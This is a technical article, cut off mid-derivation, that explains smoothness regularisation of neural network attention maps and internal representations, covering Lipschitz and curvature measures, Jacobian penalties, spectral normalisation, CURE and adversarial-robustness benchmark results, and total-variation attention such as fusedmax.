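# Smoothness Regularisation of Attention Maps and Internal Representations in Neural Networks

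## What does it mean for a network's internals to be smooth?

Smoothness regularisation is a way of training neural networks that discourages sharp changes. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training tunes them to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does its task. A smoothness regulariser adds to that loss a penalty that grows when a chosen quantity changes sharply. The quantity may be the network's output or something inside the network, such as the attention weights that govern how a language model combines words, or the vectors that represent those words. Researchers have tried such penalties mostly on image classifiers, text classifiers and small language models, hoping to make networks harder to fool and easier to understand.

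*A case for new neural network smoothness constraints* (Rosca, Weber and colleagues, 2020) describes "smooth" as a "broad, vague, catch all term". In work on attention and hidden states, the word covers at least four different properties, and a network can have one but lack another. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how a transformer works and a little calculus.

### Tokens, hidden states and attention

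A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation. The model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and passes it up through a stack of layers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, put the height of the stack at 12 to 96 layers or more. The vector that represents one token at one layer is that token's hidden state. A layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it, which *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) puts in one line, leaving out some rescaling steps:

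$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is what attention contributes, and $f_i^l$ comes from a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. Information therefore passes from one token to another only through $a_i^l$.

Attention is the work of units called heads. A head multiplies each token's hidden state by three learned matrices and so gets three vectors: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To update token $i$, the head compares its query with the key of every token $j$ in view, which gives a score $s_{ij}$. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

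$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

Dividing by the square root of $d_k$, the dimension of the key vectors, keeps the scores from growing with that dimension. The head's output for token $i$ is the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. In models that generate text, a mask sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, so their weights are zero and each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens.

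If a token has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens, softmax gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first score rises to 3, the weights become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The other two weights fall even though their scores did not change, because the weights must sum to 1. The full table of weights, with one row for each token that receives information, is the head's attention map. Vaswani and colleagues gave each attention layer eight heads, and a modern language model has hundreds or thousands in all.

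### Penalties and derivatives

Training with a penalty means minimising a sum:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda R$$

The total loss is the task loss plus $\lambda R$, where $R$ is the smoothness penalty and $\lambda$ is a weight that the experimenter picks. For a language model, the task loss is high when the model gave little probability to the token that came next. A model with one parameter, $f(x) = wx$, is enough to show the effect of $\lambda$. Suppose the single training example has a target output of 2 at $x = 1$, the task loss is the squared error, and the penalty is the square of the slope. The total loss is then $(w-2)^2 + \lambda w^2$, which is lowest at $w = 2/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0$ the model fits the example exactly. With $\lambda = 0.1$ it outputs 1.82, and with $\lambda = 1$ it outputs 1, half the right answer. A penalty that conflicts with the data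 reduces accuracy on the training examples, but accuracy on new examples may fall or rise.

Most smoothness penalties use derivatives with respect to the network's input, not its parameters. The Jacobian is the matrix of all these first derivatives, and each entry gives the rate at which one output changes as one input changes. For a function with one input and one output, it is the ordinary derivative. The derivative of $f(x) = x^2$ is $2x$, so at $x = 3$, increasing $x$ by 0.01 increases the output by about 0.06. Text tokens are discrete, so researchers differentiate with respect to their embeddings instead. However, a derivative describes only the effect of very small changes, and an attacker who swaps one word for another makes a jump in embedding space.

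The Lipschitz constant is a ceiling on how fast a function can change. The global constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs:

$$\text{Lip}(f) = \sup_{x \neq y} \frac{\lVert f(x) - f(y) \rVert}{\lVert x - y \rVert}$$

The global Lipschitz constant of $\sin x$, the most its output can change per unit change in input, is 1. The local constant is the same limit for inputs very near one point. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024) defines it as the norm of the derivative there, which is the largest factor by which the Jacobian stretches any small change. For $\sin x$, the local constant is 0 at the crest of the wave. For $x^2$, it is $2\lvert x \rvert$, which grows without limit, so $x^2$ has no finite global constant even though its local constant is finite at every point.

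Like $x^2$, standard self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant, as Kim and colleagues proved in 2021. Softmax alone does have one, and Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) confirm in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that it is exactly 1/2, where earlier papers gave 1. Attention loses this global bound because its scores multiply hidden states by one another. Castin and colleagues note that this is less alarming than it sounds, because normalisation layers keep the vectors that enter attention within a bounded region, where a finite constant exists.

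The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of a function with a single output, such as the loss. It measures how fast the gradient (the vector of first derivatives) changes. In one variable it is the second derivative, which is 2 everywhere for $x^2$ and 0 for the straight line $5x$. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) treats the size of the Hessian as a measure of how non-linear a network is, because the Hessian is zero everywhere only for linear functions. But the paper points out that this measure depends on scale, so $10x^2$ has ten times the Hessian of $x^2$ even though the two functions have the same shape. It therefore divides the size of the Hessian by the size of the gradient, which gives both functions a score of 1 at $x = 1$.

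### Four properties under one name

| What is smooth | Measure of roughness | Zero when |
|---|---|---|
| The weights along one row of an attention map | $\sum_j \lvert \alpha_{i,j+1} - \alpha_{i,j} \rvert$ (total variation) | all weights in the row are equal |
| The attention map or hidden state $g$, as the input changes | $\lVert J_g(x) \rVert_2$ (local Lipschitz constant) | very small input changes have no effect, to first order |
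| The path of hidden states from token to token, with steps $v_k = h_{k+1} - h_k$ | $\arccos \dfrac{v_{k+1} \cdot v_k}{\lVert v_{k+1} \rVert \, \lVert v_k \rVert}$ (trajectory curvature) | successive steps point the same way |
| The gradient of the output or loss $f$, as the input changes | $\lVert \nabla_x^2 f(x) \rVert_2$ (input curvature) | the gradient is not changing at $x$ |

Total variation compares neighbours inside a single row. *SPEAR* (Raghavan, Pratiush and colleagues, 2026) penalised it in a transformer that predicts material properties from X-ray diffraction patterns. The penalty is the sum of absolute differences between adjacent attention weights, averaged over heads and rows, then scaled by $\lambda$ and added to the prediction error. Adjacent positions in a diffraction pattern belong together because one peak covers several of them. In text, the nearest equivalent of a peak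 is a phrase. The attention function fusedmax, from *A Regularized Framework for Sparse and Structured Neural Attention* (2017), gives equal weight to every token in a contiguous stretch of text. It replaces softmax rather than adding a term to the loss.

A local Lipschitz constant, by contrast, bounds how much a function's output can differ between two runs on slightly different inputs, relative to the difference between those inputs. It does not measure change along the token sequence. The function can be a whole network, one attention head or the hidden state at one layer, and each has its own constant.

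Trajectory curvature measures how sharply the hidden states change direction along the text in a single run. King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, treat the hidden states of successive tokens at one layer as points on a path and measure the angle by which the path turns at each point. A path through (0,0), (1,0) and (2,0) turns by 0 degrees, while one through (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) turns by 90 degrees. The measure ignores step length, so a path with very uneven steps counts as straight if they all point the same way. King and colleagues added the average angle, weighted by $\lambda$, as a penalty to the next-token loss of a small GPT-2 model.

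Input curvature is how the gradient of $f$ changes as the whole input moves. It has little in common with the angle described above, which is also called curvature, and it applies equally to image classifiers, which have no sequence of words. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, penalised it in image classifiers, with the loss as $f$.

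An attention row whose weights vary smoothly across tokens can be more sensitive to changes in its scores than a jagged row. If a head attends to five tokens and gives the middle one a score of 10 and the rest 0, the middle token gets a weight of 0.9998. The row's total variation is then just under the maximum of 2, yet lowering the middle score by 1 reduces that token's weight by only 0.0003. If all five scores are 0, every weight is 0.2 and the total variation is zero. Raising the middle score by 1 then doubles that token's weight to 0.40, a change more than 600 times as large as in the jagged row.

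*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) proves an upper bound on an attention head's local Lipschitz constant. The bound falls as each row of the attention map concentrates on one token, because the softmax has almost no slope there. The remaining sensitivity comes from that token's value vector. Flat rows can also be stable if they are long. Among a thousand tokens with equal scores, raising one score by 1 lifts that token's weight only from 0.001 to 0.0027. Softmax is most sensitive near a tie between two tokens, reaching its maximum sensitivity of 1/2 when each holds half the weight.

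The other pairs can also vary independently. If the hidden states at some layer all became 100 times longer, every turning angle along their path would stay the same, but their sensitivity to the input would rise a hundredfold. The line $100x$ is steep but has no curvature. The ripple $0.01 \sin(100x)$ never has a slope above 1, but its second derivative reaches 100. A penalty on one of these quantities may therefore leave the others unchanged or make them worse, and evidence about one kind of smoothness does not apply to another without an argument.

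### What the penalties are meant to achieve

Researchers hope that smoother networks will be more robust. An attacker can often make a classifier err by changing an input so slightly that a person would barely notice. Suppose each class score has a Lipschitz constant of at most $K$, and the right class leads the next by a margin $m$. A change of size $\varepsilon$ shifts each score by at most $K\varepsilon$, so the right class stays ahead as long as $\varepsilon < m/(2K)$. Halving $K$ doubles this safe distance, provided the margin does not shrink too. The case for low input curvature began when Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs, made the loss of image classifiers much less curved. They asked whether penalising the curvature directly would give the same protection.

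Low input curvature might also make explanations more stable. A common way to explain a prediction is to use its gradient to rank the parts of the input by how strongly a small change in each would affect the output. Srinivas and colleagues cite work showing that, for any input, researchers could find altered inputs with very different gradient explanations. If the gradient changes slowly, nearby inputs get similar explanations. This stability would not by itself make the explanations faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model actually used.

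Another hope is that people could read smooth internals directly. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention "could yield more interpretable models" as a side benefit. Raghavan and colleagues argue that ordinary attention weights are too spiky and unstable for this, and that a smoothness penalty can gather them onto whole, recognisable features. For hidden states, *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the hypothesis that straight paths help a model predict the next token by linear extrapolation. A straight path would also be simpler for a researcher to describe.

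A broader hope is that smoothness improves generalisation, meaning performance on data outside the training set. Very large networks often generalise better than small ones, which seems to conflict with the old rule that simple models generalise best. Rosca and colleagues suggest that the rule still holds if a simple model is one that computes a smooth function rather than one with few parameters.

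However, smoothing may reduce a network's capability. Rosca and colleagues write that "a constant function is very smooth, but not very useful." They attribute part of the risk to where a constraint applies. Constraining every possible input forces the network to be smooth even in regions without data, and natural images fill only a tiny fraction of the space of possible images. The type of constraint also matters, because a strict limit on every layer stops the network from being sharp in one place and gentle in another. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) repeats the concern about hard constraints, but adds that a looser limit on the Lipschitz constant can reduce the damage.

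This worry is easy to see in language, where small changes to a text often should have large effects. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a chicken that didn't cross the road because it was too "tired" or too "wide", where the choice of word determines whether "it" is the chicken or the road. A model whose hidden states barely changed when that word changed would lose the meaning of the sentence.

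## How are smoothness penalties computed and used in deep learning?

Researchers developed most of the standard smoothness penalties on image classifiers, many of them before large language models existed. The main obstacle to using these penalties is the computation they require. Training needs the derivative of the total loss with respect to every parameter, so when the penalty is itself a derivative with respect to the input, the computer must differentiate twice. Much of the inventive work in this field has gone into reducing that computation.

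### The input gradient

Networks learn by backpropagation, an algorithm that works backwards from the loss, one layer at a time, to find its derivative with respect to each parameter. The same backward pass can continue to the input and give the input gradient, $\nabla_x \ell$, at almost no extra cost. Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, built a penalty on this. They reasoned that a small change in the input should not change the output, and added to the usual loss a term that depends on the Jacobian. The common form today is

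$$L_{\text{total}} = \ell(x) + \lambda \lVert \nabla_x \ell(x) \rVert^2$$

The first backward pass computes the input gradient. A second pass runs back through the calculations of the first to find how to adjust the parameters so that this gradient shrinks. The method was intended to improve generalisation, not to defend against attackers, and *Improving generalization performance in character recognition* (Drucker and Le Cun, 1991) reported better generalisation on that task.

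A penalty on the input gradient of the loss almost disappears on examples that the network already fits well, whereas a penalty on the output's Jacobian still applies to them. For the earlier model $f(x) = wx$, with its target of 2 at $x = 1$, the input gradient of the squared error is $2w(w-2)$. This is zero when $w = 2$, even though the output then has a slope of 2.

### Noise that acts as a penalty

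Adding random noise to the training inputs has much the same effect and needs no second backward pass. Christopher Bishop showed why in 1995, with a short Taylor expansion. Let $\varepsilon$ be noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate, and let $g$ and $H$ be the gradient and Hessian of a single output $f$ at $x$. For small noise,

$$f(x+\varepsilon) \approx f(x) + g \cdot \varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \varepsilon^\top H \varepsilon$$

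Now put this into the squared error for a target $t$ and average over the noise. The terms with an odd number of $\varepsilon$'s average to zero, and to second order the rest is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+\varepsilon)-t)^2\big] \approx (f(x)-t)^2 + \sigma^2 \lVert g \rVert^2 + \sigma^2 (f(x)-t)\, \mathrm{tr}\, H$$

where $\mathrm{tr}\,H$ is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries. The last term contains the network's error, $f(x)-t$. Once the network predicts the average target at each input, these errors cancel out, leaving a penalty on the squared gradient with $\lambda = \sigma^2$.

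The result is exact for $f(x) = wx$. The average of $(w(1+\varepsilon)-2)^2$ is $(w-2)^2 + \sigma^2 w^2$, so noise with a variance of 0.1 lowers the model's best output from 2 to 1.82, as does an explicit penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$. The expansion needs more terms when the noise is larger, and Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011) derived the higher-order terms.

### Penalties on hidden representations

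The same idea works inside a network. An autoencoder compresses its input $x$ into a hidden vector $h$ and reconstructs the input from it. The contractive autoencoder, also from 2011, adds the penalty $\lambda \lVert J_h(x) \rVert_F^2$, where $J_h$ is the Jacobian of $h$ with respect to the input and the squared Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of its entries. Reconstruction requires $h$ to differ between training examples, while the penalty discourages any other sensitivity, so $h$ ends up responding mainly to the kinds of variation that occur in the data.

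If the encoder is a single layer of sigmoid units, $h_j = \text{sigmoid}(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$, the penalty has a simple formula:

$$\lVert J_h(x) \rVert_F^2 = \sum_j \big(h_j(1-h_j)\big)^2 \lVert w_j \rVert^2$$

Training can reduce the penalty by shrinking the weights, or by pushing units towards 0 or 1, where the sigmoid is nearly flat. A unit at 0.99 contributes about 1/640 as much as a unit at 0.5 with the same weights. The penalty can also fall without any substantive change if the encoder's weights shrink and the decoder's grow to compensate. Making the encoder and decoder share their weights prevents this.

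A graph-Laplacian penalty uses no input derivatives at all. The researcher decides which examples ought to have similar representations, gives each such pair $i,j$ a weight $A_{ij}$, and penalises the squared distances between them:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2 = \mathrm{tr}(Z^\top L Z)$$

The rows of $Z$ are the representations. The graph Laplacian $L$ is $D - A$, where $A$ holds the link weights and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the row sums of $A$. For example, if three examples form a chain with links of weight 1 and have the one-number representations 0, 1 and 3, the penalty is the sum of the squared differences across the links, $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$. The penalty takes little computation, but it works only if the links are chosen sensibly, and it reaches zero when all linked representations are identical. If the examples were neighbouring tokens in a text, a large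 penalty weight $\lambda$ would push their hidden states towards a single vector.

### Estimating a Jacobian's size with random vectors

For a network with many outputs, even first derivatives become expensive. One backward pass gives one row of the Jacobian, so the exact Frobenius norm takes as many passes as there are outputs. That means 1,000 passes for ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, and about 50,000 for a language model with that many possible next tokens. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, got around this by estimating the norm from random vectors. A network with two inputs and two outputs is enough to see how. Let its Jacobian be

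$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The squared Frobenius norm of $J$ is $9 + 1 + 0 + 4 = 14$. If $v$ is a random vector whose two entries are each $+1$ or $-1$, then $vJ$ adds or subtracts the rows of $J$. For $v = (1, 1)$ the result is $(3, 3)$, with a squared length of 18. For $v = (1, -1)$ it is $(3, -1)$, with a squared length of 10. The other two choices of $v$ only flip the signs, so the average squared length over all four is 14, which equals the squared Frobenius norm.

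This works for any matrix. If the rows are $r_1$ and $r_2$, then

$$\lVert v_1 r_1 + v_2 r_2 \rVert^2 = v_1^2 \lVert r_1 \rVert^2 + v_2^2 \lVert r_2 \rVert^2 + 2 v_1 v_2\, (r_1 \cdot r_2)$$

In the example, the first two terms are always 10 and 4, and the last is $+4$ or $-4$ with equal chance, so it averages to zero. One backward pass computes $vJ$ without building $J$, because $vJ$ is the gradient of a single number, the weighted sum of outputs $v \cdot z$.

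Hoffman and colleagues draw their random vectors with length 1, so they multiply the result by the number of outputs $C$:

$$\lVert J \rVert_F^2 = C\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat v J \rVert^2$$

A single estimate is rough. In the example, $\hat v = (1,0)$ gives 20 and $\hat v = (0,1)$ gives 8. But training averages over a batch of examples, and the error shrinks with the square root of the number of random vectors in the batch. With batches of 100 images and one vector per image, networks were nearly identical to those trained with the exact penalty. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual for LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and about twice as long for ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier.

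On MNIST, the penalty cut the average Jacobian norm from 32.9 to 1.1, and test accuracy was 99.0% with it and 98.9% without it. Weight decay, the common penalty on parameter size, lowered the norm only to 4.6. With ten training images per digit, accuracy was 84.5% with the Jacobian penalty and 83.3% without it, a gap about as large as the error margins. The penalty therefore made a small network far less sensitive to changes in its input without visibly reducing accuracy, although MNIST is so easy that a large drop was unlikely.

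*Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) found that a random projection lost no accuracy compared with the full calculation, and that penalising the raw class scores worked somewhat better than penalising the softmax probabilities. Random projections are still in use. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) gives one version with random vectors on the output side and another with random vectors on the input side. Input-side vectors let the researcher choose which changes to penalise, such as only those at right angles to the input.

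### Limiting the weights

A Jacobian penalty constrains the function at the training examples but may constrain it little elsewhere. Spectral normalisation limits the whole function through its weights. The spectral norm $\sigma$ of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, so it is the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer. For the 2-by-2 matrix above, $\sigma$ is 3.26, slightly below the Frobenius norm of $\sqrt{14} \approx 3.74$, which combines the stretching in every direction. Power iteration finds $\sigma$ by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the matrix and its transpose, rescaling each time, until the vector settles on the direction that the matrix stretches most.

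Luo and colleagues describe two ways to use this number. Yoshida and Miyato (2017) add a penalty for the spectral norm of each of the $L$ weight matrices:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sigma_l^2$$

Miyato and colleagues (2018) instead divide each weight matrix by its spectral norm, which fixes every linear layer's Lipschitz constant at 1. They developed this for generative adversarial networks, where one network produces images and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. Discriminators had been unstable in training, and normalising their weights improved the generated images.

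The Lipschitz constant of a stack of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. If every linear layer and every activation function (the simple non-linear step between linear layers) has a constant of 1, the network cannot increase the distance between two inputs. This bound holds for all inputs, so it can be used to guarantee that no attack below a certain size will succeed. Tsuzuku and colleagues (2018) train for such a guarantee directly. To protect against changes of size $c$, they add $\sqrt{2}\, c\, \text{Lip}(f)$ to the score of every wrong class during training, so the network must learn to score the correct class above the others by more than this amount.

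The product of the layers' spectral norms can be a very loose bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they leave every input unchanged, with a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the product of their spectral norms is 100. Forcing both layers to have norm 1 would change this function even though its Lipschitz constant is already 1. The constraint also makes networks with ReLU, the most common activation, less expressive, because ReLU discards part of the signal at each layer by replacing negative numbers with zero, and no linear layer may amplify what is left. Anil and colleagues (2019) proposed an activation that sorts small groups of numbers instead, which preserves all the values.

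### Curvature from gradient differences

Penalties on second derivatives require much more computation. For a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 input numbers, the Hessian has 9.4 million entries. For a text of 1,000 tokens with 768 numbers per embedding, it would have nearly 600 billion. Training also requires another round of differentiation to find how all these entries depend on the parameters.

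Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues avoid the Hessian by comparing two gradients. Their method, CURE (short for curvature regularisation), rests on the approximation

$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla \ell(x + hz) - \nabla \ell(x)}{h}$$

where $z$ is a direction and $h$ a small step. With $\ell(x) = x^3$, whose gradient is $3x^2$, a step of 0.1 from $x=1$ gives $(3.63 - 3)/0.1 = 6.3$, close to the true second derivative of 6. The average of $\lVert Hz \rVert^2$ over random Gaussian $z$ is the squared Frobenius norm of the Hessian, by the same argument as for the Jacobian. The finite step is useful in itself. A ReLU network is made of flat pieces joined at kinks, so the exact Hessian of its class scores is zero almost everywhere, and penalising it would achieve nothing. A finite step can cross the kinks and register the bend.

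Random directions turned out to be wasteful, because the loss curves sharply in only a few directions. The gradient tends to point along the sharpest of them. Across 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images (small photographs in ten classes), the overlap between the two directions averaged 0.43, where two random directions would overlap by about 0.02. CURE therefore takes $z$ to be the sign of each gradient entry, scaled to length 1, and penalises

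$$\lVert \nabla \ell(x + hz) - \nabla \ell(x) \rVert^2$$

This takes two backward passes, whereas adversarial training against a strong attack needs around ten.

The paper also gives a reason to expect robustness from low curvature. Let $c$ be the rise in loss that causes a mistake, $g$ the gradient and $\nu$ the greatest curvature in any direction. If the loss is roughly quadratic near the input, the smallest change that fools the classifier has a length of at least

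$$\frac{\lVert g \rVert}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\lVert g \rVert^2}} - 1\right)$$

If $c$ and $\lVert g \rVert$ are both 1, this distance is 1 when the curvature is close to zero, 0.5 when it is 4 and 0.33 when it is 12.

### Which gains survived strong attacks

Many published defences have failed because their inventors tested them against weak attacks. A common cause is gradient masking, where the gradient near an input becomes tiny or misleading, so attacks that follow it fail to find small harmful changes that still exist. An obvious concern is that a smoothness penalty causes gradient masking, since it shrinks gradients on purpose.

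Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested CURE on CIFAR-10 with projected gradient descent, an attack that changes an image in many small steps to increase the loss. Each pixel value could change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. An ordinary ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 94.9% and a robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) of zero. After 20 rounds of further training with CURE, it had 81.2% clean and 36.3% robust accuracy, compared with 79.4% and 43.7% for adversarial training. On a larger network, CURE reached 83.1% and 41.4%, but adversarial training did better on both measures, at 87.3% and 45.8%. Running the attack for up to 100 steps instead of 20 lowered CURE's robust accuracy on the larger network only to 41.1%, and an attack that used no gradients was less effective.

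*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) independently tested CURE using a new method, AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, including a random search that uses no gradients, and counts an input as misclassified if any of them succeeds. Robust accuracy fell from 41.4% to 38.5% for CURE's larger network and from 47.0% to 44.0% for a well-known adversarially trained network. Other defences fell much further, one of them from 66.9% to 26.9%. CURE therefore does improve robustness, but by less than adversarial training does, and it lowers clean accuracy by more than ten points.

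Qin and colleagues (2019) got better results with a related penalty on how far the loss departs from a straight line near each image, which also implicitly penalises the Hessian. Their network had a robust accuracy of 52.8% under AutoAttack, no lower than the published figure. Croce and Hein mostly tested networks that each group had trained itself, so part of this advantage may come from differences in network or training recipe.

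### Low-curvature networks

CURE still needs extra backward passes, and it controls curvature only near the training images. Srinivas and colleagues looked for a penalty that depends on the parameters alone. They take normalised curvature (Hessian size over gradient size) and break it down layer by layer. For a function made of two steps, $f(x) = f_2(f_1(x))$, with one number in and one out, the chain rule gives

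$$C_f(x) \le C_{f_1}(x) + C_{f_2}(f_1(x)) \cdot \lvert f_1'(x) \rvert$$

where $C$ is the normalised curvature. The second step's curvature counts in proportion to the slope of the first. Take $f(x) = (3x)^2$ at $x = 1$. The first step, $3x$, has no curvature and a slope of 3. The second squares the number 3 and has a normalised curvature of $2/6 = 1/3$. The bound is $3 \times 1/3 = 1$, which is also the exact value. With more layers, each layer's curvature counts in proportion to the product of all the slopes before it, and in networks with many units per layer a factor for the width comes in as well.

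Linear layers have no curvature, so all of it comes from the activations. The paper replaces ReLU with a smooth function called centred softplus:

$$s_0(x;\beta) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\left(\frac{1 + e^{\beta x}}{2}\right)$$

Its normalised curvature is never more than $\beta$. When $\beta$ is very large the function is practically ReLU, and as $\beta$ approaches zero it becomes the straight line $x/2$. Training adjusts a separate $\beta$ for each activation layer. Spectral normalisation holds the slope of most linear layers at 1. The exceptions are the batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signal to keep training stable. Normalising these fully made training fail, so each has its own adjustable ceiling $\gamma$ on its slope. The penalty is then just

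$$R = \lambda_\beta \sum_i \beta_i + \lambda_\gamma \sum_j \log \gamma_j$$

with no input derivatives in it. The analysis leaves out self-attention, so it does not apply to transformers as it stands.

The main experiments trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The table's results under a stronger attack come from a longer version of the paper, *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022). "Gradient penalty" means double backpropagation.

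| Training method | Normalised curvature | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, attack of size 0.15 | Robust accuracy, stronger attack | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 271 | 77.4% | 23.4% | 22.1% | 100 |
| Low-curvature network | 70 | 77.3% | 25.6% | 23.7% | 160 |
| Gradient penalty | 89 | 77.2% | 49.2% | 50.3% | 270 |
| Low-curvature network with gradient penalty | 25 | 77.3% | 53.0% | 52.5% | 350 |
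| CURE | 116 | 76.5% | 49.6% | 50.1% | 500 |
| Adversarial training | 64 | 77.0% | 54.8% | 55.2% | 500 |

The low-curvature design cut normalised curvature by about three quarters with almost no change in clean accuracy, but on its own it barely improved robustness. When it was combined with the gradient penalty, a method then thirty years old, most of the gain came from the penalty, and low curvature added only two to four points. The combination came close to the robustness of adversarial training in less time.

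These results also raise the possibility that much of CURE's effect comes from smaller gradients, although Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took its success as evidence that low curvature is what makes adversarially trained networks robust. In this experiment, CURE and the gradient penalty both reduced the average gradient from 19.7 to 8.9 and reached almost the same robust accuracy. The CURE network had higher normalised curvature than the low-curvature network, which was hardly robust. CURE can reduce gradients because it penalises the difference between two gradients, which falls when both shrink.

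The comparison makes the penalties look somewhat better than they are. Adversarial training used an attack of only three steps and size 0.1, which is weaker than some of the test attacks. The test attacks were also small, at most 0.2, whereas Croce and Hein use 0.5 for the same kind of attack on CIFAR-10.

The longer version of the paper also tested each component on its own. The standard network had a curvature of 271. Centred softplus alone reduced this to 57, and the limit on batch normalisation alone reduced it to 66, both as good as the full design. Spectral normalisation of the convolutional layers, which requires the most computation, did not lower curvature when used alone (359), probably because the batch normalisation layers made up for the lost slope. Constraining one part of a network therefore requires checking that another part has not cancelled the effect.

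Srinivas and colleagues found that gradients were more than ten times larger on test images than on training images, with or without a gradient penalty, although normalised curvature was much more consistent between the two sets. A low penalty on the training examples at the end of training is therefore weak evidence that the network is smooth on new inputs.

### The methods in 2026

The review by Luo and colleagues covers largely the same families of methods and finds none clearly best. Limits on weights are simple and scale to large models, but they control only a loose upper bound on sensitivity. Gradient penalties act on sensitivity directly, but they require repeated differentiation and work only near the points where they are applied. Special activations and architectures give firmer control but may make the network less expressive. The result is also hard to measure, because computing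 a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard and the exact methods work only for small networks. In the doctoral thesis *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, Luo (2025), the review's first author, adds that most past research tested penalties empirically and left the underlying principles less explored.

Rocamora and colleagues (2024) measure the distance between two texts by counting the characters an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. They train convolutional text classifiers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in that measure, so one edit can shift the margin between two classes by at most 1. This bound guarantees robustness to a set number of edits. According to the review, several redesigned transformers have tighter bounds, but constraining their Lipschitz constant so that they are both stable to train and robust is still an open problem.

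## Can attention weights be smoothed across neighbouring tokens?

A transformer computes its attention maps on every run, so a penalty on their shape takes little extra computation and needs no derivatives with respect to the input. The researcher does have to decide what counts as a smooth row. For a row of weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_n$, the main candidates are total variation (the sum of the jumps between neighbours), the sum of squared second differences $D_2$, and entropy $H$:

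$$D_2 = \sum_j (\alpha_{j+1} - 2\alpha_j + \alpha_{j-1})^2, \qquad H = -\sum_j \alpha_j \ln \alpha_j$$

The second difference, the discrete form of a second derivative, compares each weight with the average of its two neighbours. Entropy measures how spread out the row's weights are, from 0 when one token has all the weight to $\ln n$ when all $n$ tokens have equal weight.

| Row of weights | Total variation | Squared second differences | Entropy |
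|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 1.19 |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 1.19 |
| 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0, 0.17, 0.33, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.01 |

The top two rows contain the same weights in a different order. Entropy does not depend on order, so it is the same for both rows, and an entropy penalty cannot make neighbours more alike. The bottom two rows both climb from 0 to 0.5, one in a single jump and the other in equal steps. Their total variation is the same, so a total variation penalty allows sharp edges as long as the row is flat elsewhere. A penalty on second differences penalises the jump but not the steady slope. *Smooth Model Compression without Fine-Tuning* (2025) tried penalties on both first and second differences of a network's parameters, rather than its attention, and added the second-difference penalty because it leaves linear trends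 unpenalised.

### Fusedmax

Fusedmax builds total variation into the attention function itself. Vlad Niculae and Mathieu Blondel derived it in *A Regularized Framework for Sparse and Structured Neural Attention* by starting from the fact that softmax solves an optimisation problem. Of all the rows $y$ of non-negative weights that sum to 1, softmax picks the one with the largest value of $y \cdot s + H(y)$, where $s$ is the list of scores. The first term favours putting all the weight on the highest score, and the second favours spreading it out. Replacing the entropy $H(y)$ with $-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert y \rVert^2$ gives an older function called sparsemax, which can set weights to exactly zero. Fusedmax also subtracts the total variation:

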